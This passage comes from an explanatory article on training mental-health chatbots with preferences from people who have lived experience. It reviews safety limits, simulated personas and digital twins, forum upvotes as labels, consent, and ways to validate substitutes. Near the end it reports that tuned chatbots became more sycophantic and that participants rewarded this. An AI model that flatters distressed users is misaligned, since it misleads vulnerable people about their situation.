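With equal weights, the chatbot picks the reply that drops the subject. The developer could raise the weight on safety, but the chatbot picks the reply that asks about danger only if that weight is between about 0.57 and 0.67. Above that range, it gives the helpline number and ends the chat. The range would be different for another message, so no single weight will work for every message. With a limit of 0, the chatbot picks the reply that asks about danger, and the developer doesn't have to adjust the weights.

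Reward scores have no natural zero, so someone has to judge which replies are acceptable to send before a limit can be set. Beikzadeh and colleagues' safety rankings couldn't be used to set one because GPT-5 always named a best reply, even if all five were dangerous.

It also matters whether the limit applies to every reply or only to the average. The simplest approach in training is to raise the weight on safety whenever the average safety score falls below the minimum, and lower it again once the score recovers. But 99 replies that score 2 and one that scores −10 average 1.88, which would pass easily. To stop that one terrible reply, the developer also has to check each reply before the chatbot sends it.

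A limit that is too strict produces the cold, generic replies that one of Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists warned about. Clinicians agree more on specific questions than on overall safety, so a developer could build the limit from a checklist of items such as whether a reply gives information about suicide methods or advises someone to stop their medication suddenly. People with lived experience could add items clinicians might not think of, such as whether a reply would be dangerous if a violent partner read it. They could then rank only the replies that pass, so their preferences can do less harm.

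Sometimes none of the replies will pass, and the chatbot must send something else, such as a prewritten message or an offer to connect the person to a human. Many people will see that message at one of the worst moments of their lives. It would be worth asking people who have been through such a moment to rank several versions and say whether they would have kept reading.

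## Can simulated people or existing posts replace a survey?

Asking people who have been suicidal to rank chatbot replies is slow and expensive, and some will find it upsetting. Developers can instead prompt a language model to answer as those people would, or infer preferences from what people have already posted online.

Simulating participants can cost far less than recruiting people. Nautilus' *Why Are We Using Machines to Study Our Inner Lives* mentions exploratory research that cost $2,125 with AI participants, compared with an estimated $375,000 with people. Simulation also spares people from reading repeated accounts of abuse. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), a study of simulated students with ADHD, argues that simulation can expose harmful designs before real learners encounter them, but recommends using it alongside research with people who have lived experience, not as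 a replacement.

Simulated answers can also be accurate. Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, describes a study in *Nature* that found models such as GPT-4 predict the outcomes of many social science experiments surprisingly well. But an experiment's outcome is usually an average over many people, which is easier to predict than one person's choice.

### Three jobs for a persona

A persona can fill gaps in a real person's answers. Suppose a woman who has had depression ranks replies to 20 messages, and a language model uses her rankings to predict how she would rank replies to 200 more. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) uses the term "digital twin" for a model prompted with someone's earlier answers and other personal information. The twin has to be accurate about her in particular, which researchers can check by withholding some of her real rankings and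 comparing them with its predictions.

Personas can also stand in for a group, each based only on a description such as "a woman of 40 with moderate depression". Together, they need to match both the group's average answer and the variety of its answers, because a hundred personas that all answer alike provide only one opinion.

Finally, a persona can judge a finished chatbot. This is less demanding if the developer only wants to know which of several models people would like best. But the judge must not share the mistakes of whoever supplied the training labels. Beikzadeh and colleagues risked this by using GPT-5 personas both to supply the labels and to judge the result.

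### Real people and their simulated doubles

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested simulated people against the real ones in *PRISM-X*. They invited back the participants who had rated chatbots for the original PRISM dataset in 2023, and 530 of the 1,500 took part two years later. Each person compared four models, all versions of Meta's Llama:

- an untuned model, as Meta released it
- a model trained with DPO on all the PRISM participants' ratings together
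- a model trained on the same ratings but tuned to each individual
- a model that received a written description of the person, based on their demographic details and in some cases a summary of their preferences.

The individually tuned model learned a small set of numbers for each participant and processed them before the participant's message. Its training combined two DPO losses, one using the participant's own numbers and one using a generic set that would also work for people who weren't in the training data.

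Participants had one conversation about anything they liked, one about their values, one about something controversial and one about their emotional wellbeing. In each, they wrote an opening message and saw replies from four models side by side, without knowing which model wrote which. They picked a favourite, continued talking to all four models for at least two minutes, and then ranked and rated them.

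| Model | Favourite first reply | Final rating out of 100, compared with the untuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the individual | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Tuned on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Untuned | 22.0% | – |
| Given a description of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 |

People clearly preferred the model tuned to them to the untuned one, but barely preferred it to the model tuned on everyone's ratings. The difference between the two tuned models was statistically significant in the final ratings but not in the final rankings. The tuned models also did better in conversations about emotional wellbeing, a topic the original study hadn't assigned.

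Length explains part of this. The tuned models' first replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the untuned model, and the odds of people choosing a reply rose 57% with each extra 100 characters. After the researchers adjusted for length, the individually tuned model kept a significant lead over the untuned one, but the other tuned model lost much of its advantage. The model with the written description wrote the shortest replies, which explains most of its poor result. Tuning also made the models more sycophantic and more inclined to act like a friend, and people favored both traits.

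These results suggest that a small project can get most of the benefit by pooling everyone's rankings, so it may not need a digital twin of each participant. That might not hold for survivors who need opposite things from a chatbot. PRISM's participants also gave only about 46 ratings each on average, which isn't much for learning one person's tastes.

Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, using the person's demographic details, values and description of how an AI should behave. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's real conversations and ranked the four models. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking the models.

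Both versions matched people's overall preferences closely, with correlations of at least 0.98, though that is not a hard test with only four models. The version that read the real conversations put the top two in the wrong order. Predicting individuals was much harder:

| Source of the prediction | Named the person's favourite | Agreed about a pair of models |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 50% |
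| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32.3% | about 56% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the person's conversations | 40.1% | about 61% |
| The person's own ratings | 68.8% | about 79% |

The last column converts Kendall's tau, the paper's measure of agreement between rankings, into the approximate share of pairs on which the rankings agree. The bottom row shows how consistent people were with themselves by comparing their rankings with the ratings they gave in the same sitting. Even a perfect digital twin couldn't be expected to match people's rankings much better than their own ratings did.

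By the paper's estimates, about a third of people ranked the individually tuned model first. A program that always named that model would therefore have done about as well as GPT-4o did after its own conversations.

GPT-4o was also badly biased by the order in which the models were listed. After its own conversations, it ranked the first model listed as the best 44.9% of the time and the last 7.2% of the time. People showed only a slight preference for the last position. The researchers had shuffled the models, so this bias cancelled out over 1,855 trials. That helps explain how the simulation could get the overall order right but most individuals' preferences wrong.

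The conversations also differed. The simulated users favoured stock debates such as universal basic income, and only real people brought up abortion or Israel and Palestine. Real people's conversations were most varied when the subject was emotional wellbeing, but the simulated conversations on that subject closely resembled one another.

The simulated users also flattered the chatbots far more than people did. In real conversations, flattery from either side led to more from the other, but in simulated ones, the chatbot flattered less after the user flattered more. A developer who tested a chatbot only on simulated users could therefore miss flattery that would escalate with real users.

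### Average patients and outsiders' impressions

Kirk and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which is now an old model, using what they describe as a common but fairly basic way of simulating people. Newer models also produce simulated people who are too alike. *The Average Patient* (2026) had 17 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, fill in psychiatric questionnaires as patients, and compared their answers with real people's.

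One questionnaire, the PHQ-9, scores nine symptoms of depression from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). One person with a total of 18 might have six symptoms nearly every day and none of the other three, while another might score 2 on all nine. The simulated patients were nearly all like the second person. At totals from 15 to 24, at least 99% of their responses included every symptom other than suicidal thoughts, compared with only about 50% to 60% of real people's responses. Across the questionnaires, two real people with the same total differed 1.5 to 11 times as much as two simulated ones.

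Part of the researchers' explanation is that simulated people can differ only through what their personas tell the model and through chance in each answer. A persona that names one of four levels of severity carries at most two bits of information, enough to tell four kinds of people apart. Longer personas carry more information, but the models used it poorly. When they answered as 400 clients with different life stories, only 43% to 68% of their answer patterns were distinct, compared with 97% to 98% for real people.

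The study also used data from an experiment in which students pretended to have been injured to get money off their tuition. They answered "not at all" to questions about trauma symptoms 90% as often as genuinely injured students with the same total scores, while the figure for every model was 37% or lower. The pretending students therefore imitated patients better than any of the models did, though there were only 39 of them.

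Larger models and more reasoning didn't fix the lack of variation. Adding a biography to the persona raised variation only from 16% to 23% of the real amount. Showing the model five questionnaires that real people had filled in raised it to 48%, and in simulated interviews, giving the model a real person's symptoms restored half to two thirds of the variation. The most effective remedies therefore require the kind of data that simulation was meant to replace. Reporting symptoms differs from ranking replies, but simulated people whose symptoms vary too little seem unlikely to vary much in which replies they find comforting.

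Personas can also get a group's typical view wrong. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compares answers from 3,200 people with those of four models from 2023 that played people of 16 identities, defined by race, gender, age or disability. For each identity, the researchers checked whether the model's answers were closer to what members of the group wrote or to what outsiders wrote when describing or imitating them.

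Several personas gave answers closer to the outsiders' answers, most consistently the personas of non-binary people and people with impaired vision. When asked to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 said it couldn't fully see images of crowds at the border, as if impaired vision must shape a person's view of everything. Wang and colleagues suggest this happens because online text rarely states who wrote it. When a text does mention an identity, the writer often doesn't share that identity.

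They also found flattening, where a model's answers vary less than people's, since training rewards it for producing the most likely text. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-4 tended to use only three of five possible positions. Making its word choice more random didn't make its answers as varied as people's, even at a setting where it began to write nonsense. Using a name that suggested a person's race and gender, instead of stating them, often brought the answers from personas of Black men and women closer to what members of those groups wrote, but differences remained.

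The personas did not lean towards outsiders' views when judging whether a message was toxic, because identity made little difference to the answers. Wang and colleagues therefore think replacing people may be more acceptable for labelling than for asking what someone's life is like. Ranking replies is closer to labelling, so this gives some support to using personas as raters.

However, in *Beyond Keywords*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2025) found that models reproduced labels from people biased against autism better than labels from people who were accepting of it or had many autistic traits. The researchers asked four small open models to identify speech hostile to autistic people, and gave them examples labelled by each of these groups and by people with few autistic traits.

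The models relied heavily on keywords. They often marked "aspie" as hostile even when autistic people used it about themselves. They also failed to flag descriptions of autism as a "deficit" or an "illness", despite 58 examples in which people had labelled such language anti-autistic. Larger models might do better, but if a simulated rater makes these mistakes, a chatbot trained on its rankings could learn to use insulting descriptions of autism instead of the words autistic people use for themselves.

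Personas are safer to use for finding what a survey has missed, because a suggestion can be useful even if no real person would have made it. Wang and colleagues found that the models didn't need identities to produce a wide range of ideas. Personas with random personal details, such as a cat and a favourite meal, usually gave the widest range. A team could also use personas to find confusing questions before paying anyone to answer.

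### Posts as preferences

Online forums contain millions of replies that real people wrote to others in distress, often with votes showing how readers received them. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) uses signals such as upvotes and replies to draw preference pairs from eating disorder communities, including about 9.2 million Reddit posts. It argues that this avoids the consent problems of asking people to label such material and the risk of retraumatising them.

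*Aligning with Lived Experience* built the COPES dataset from 4,455 Reddit posts, written between 2011 and 2021 by people seeking support. GPT-4.1 wrote a preferred and a rejected reply, basing the preferred replies on the comments and the rejected ones on 11 kinds of bad support, such as dismissing the person's feelings. The researchers first trained three small models to imitate the preferred replies, then trained them with DPO on the pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

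They split each new reply into separate recommendations and counted a recommendation as a match if it was close enough to one that commenters had made on similar posts. The table shows the average share of recommendations that matched.

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After imitation and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MediPhi, a medical model | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

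The two general models improved by more than half, while the medical model hardly changed. Nearly all of the gain came from imitation. The preference pairs added almost nothing, possibly because the rejected replies were too obviously bad to be of much use in training.

The gains also differed between communities. On posts about trauma and abuse, Gemma's score roughly doubled after both stages of training, while Qwen's rose by 20%. On posts about mood disorders, the medical model's score fell by 7.5%.

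Training also changed the kind of advice the models gave. The general models had mostly suggested ways for people to soothe themselves or see their situation differently. After training, they offered more practical problem solving and less emotional support, though emotional support was still the most common approach for trauma and abuse.

Redditors may give more practical advice than chatbots do. But the method could also have produced some of this shift, because summarizing preserves advice better than personal stories. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can miss personal stories and validation. For example, a reply that said only "I've been there, and I'm glad you wrote" would contain no recommendation to match. The researchers did all the human checks themselves, so nobody from the communities judged whether the new replies were better.

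*LLUMI* used votes more directly. It collected over 310,000 post-comment pairs from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, and trained a model to imitate popular comments. It then made 4,390 preference pairs, mostly by pairing a very high-scoring comment with a very low-scoring one, and added the 675 pairs from crowd workers' ratings.

In the first survey, crowd workers gave the original Reddit comments an average of 2.93 out of 5 for empathy, compared with 4.27 for GPT-5-nano and 4.36 for the model trained on votes. It is unclear how much the 675 extra pairs helped. The model's score for connection rose from 3.98 to 4.06 in the second survey, but the score for Reddit comments fell from 2.69 to 1.94, so differences in the raters or posts must have changed scores by far more than the model's apparent gain. In a separate comparison of the models' writing, the average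 reply also grew from 239 words to 331.

### What upvotes measure

An upvote shows that a reader approved of a comment, but most readers aren't the person it was written for. *LLUMI* warns that votes may reflect writing style, popularity or what feels good to bystanders. For example, a rousing comment about how much the world needs someone may get hundreds of upvotes but still leave that person feeling more alone.

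Votes also depend on how many people see a comment. Suppose 200 people read the first comment on a post and one in ten upvotes it, giving it 20 votes. A better comment arrives late, when only four people are reading, and two of them upvote it. Readers were five times as likely to upvote the second comment, but the first leads by 18 votes. That is more than the minimum gap of 15 that *LLUMI* required for a pair of comments. In a survey, everyone would have read both. A thank-you from the original poster might be better evidence than votes, though people also thank strangers out of politeness.

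A forum's members are no more representative than a survey's volunteers, and researchers usually know less about them. Someone who comments on a post about psychosis may have had it, or may be a worried parent or a passer-by. Norms also differ between forums. *LLUMI* used r/SuicideWatch partly because it is strongly moderated, and warns that if a community rewards harmful behaviour, a model trained on its votes could learn to repeat that behaviour. Some online groups about eating disorders, for example, encourage people to starve themselves.

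The posts in these datasets are also unusual. *Aligning with Lived Experience* cites research finding that almost 35% of posts on health forums get no answer, and proposes chatbots as a way to help. But COPES includes only posts with several well-received comments. If people ignore posts that are confusing, frightening or repetitive, a model trained on COPES has learned least about the people it is meant to help.

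### What consent covers

People who post on a public forum agree to let strangers read their posts, but not necessarily to have them used to train a chatbot. An ethics board exempted COPES from review because the researchers analysed public posts and had no contact with the writers. The researchers plan to release post identifiers instead of the text, which gives the writers some privacy. *LLUMI*'s consent process covered the people who rated replies on Prolific, not those who had posted on r/SuicideWatch.

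Collecting preferences from existing posts avoids upsetting people with a survey, but it does so without asking for their consent. In *PRISM-X*, participants rated the acceptability of methods for personalising a chatbot at 74 out of 100 when the methods used their explicit answers, and 52.5 when they inferred preferences. Participants weren't asked about forum posts, but the result suggests that people care whether they are asked for their preferences or have them inferred. Researchers could ask a forum's moderators and members before using its posts, and leave out anything that people have since deleted.

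### Testing a substitute

A developer who wants to use personas or posts needs some real rankings to test them against, and should keep these out of training. For a digital twin, the developer only needs to hold back some of each person's answers. If personas stand in for a group, the developer should hold back all the answers from some people, to test whether the personas work for people whose answers they weren't given.

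The substitute should also have to beat simple alternatives, such as always choosing the most popular reply or running the same model without a persona. It can't realistically be expected to match people's answers more closely than people match their own when asked again. A persona's consistency is much weaker evidence of accuracy. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* points out that a stable persona may be a stable stereotype, and that its stability can make it seem more credible than it should.

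With enough real answers, researchers can correct a substitute's average. Suppose personas prefer a reply that asks a question in 70% of 2,000 comparisons. The researchers also show a random 200 of these comparisons to real people. People prefer the question in 60% of the 200, and the personas prefer it in 72%. The personas overstate the preference by 12 points, so a better estimate for all 2,000 is 58%. This correction can make a small survey's estimate more precise, but only if the personas tend to prefer the question in the same comparisons as people do. Otherwise, the corrected figure may be less precise than the 200 real answers alone.

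Results for each subgroup matter because a good average can hide a failure. If a substitute is right 75% of the time for 180 people with depression and 45% of the time for 20 people with psychosis, its overall accuracy is 72%. If each person gives one answer, the 45% figure has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. That is enough to show that the substitute works worse for people with psychosis, but the developer would need to recruit more of them to find out how much worse. The developer also needs to check the variety of answers within each subgroup, because personas can match a group's average while leaving out everyone whose answers are far from it.

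The final judge should be independent of whatever produced the labels. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) used three AI raters from different companies and didn't show them the persona prompts, partly because models tend to favour their own writing. This is better than using one model for everything, but models from different companies may share misconceptions about anorexia. People with the relevant experience should therefore judge at least a sample of the finished chatbot's replies, ideally including some people who supplied no training data. In *PRISM-X*, the people who judged the tuned models had also provided the ratings used to train them, and they rewarded the sycophancy that the training had increased.
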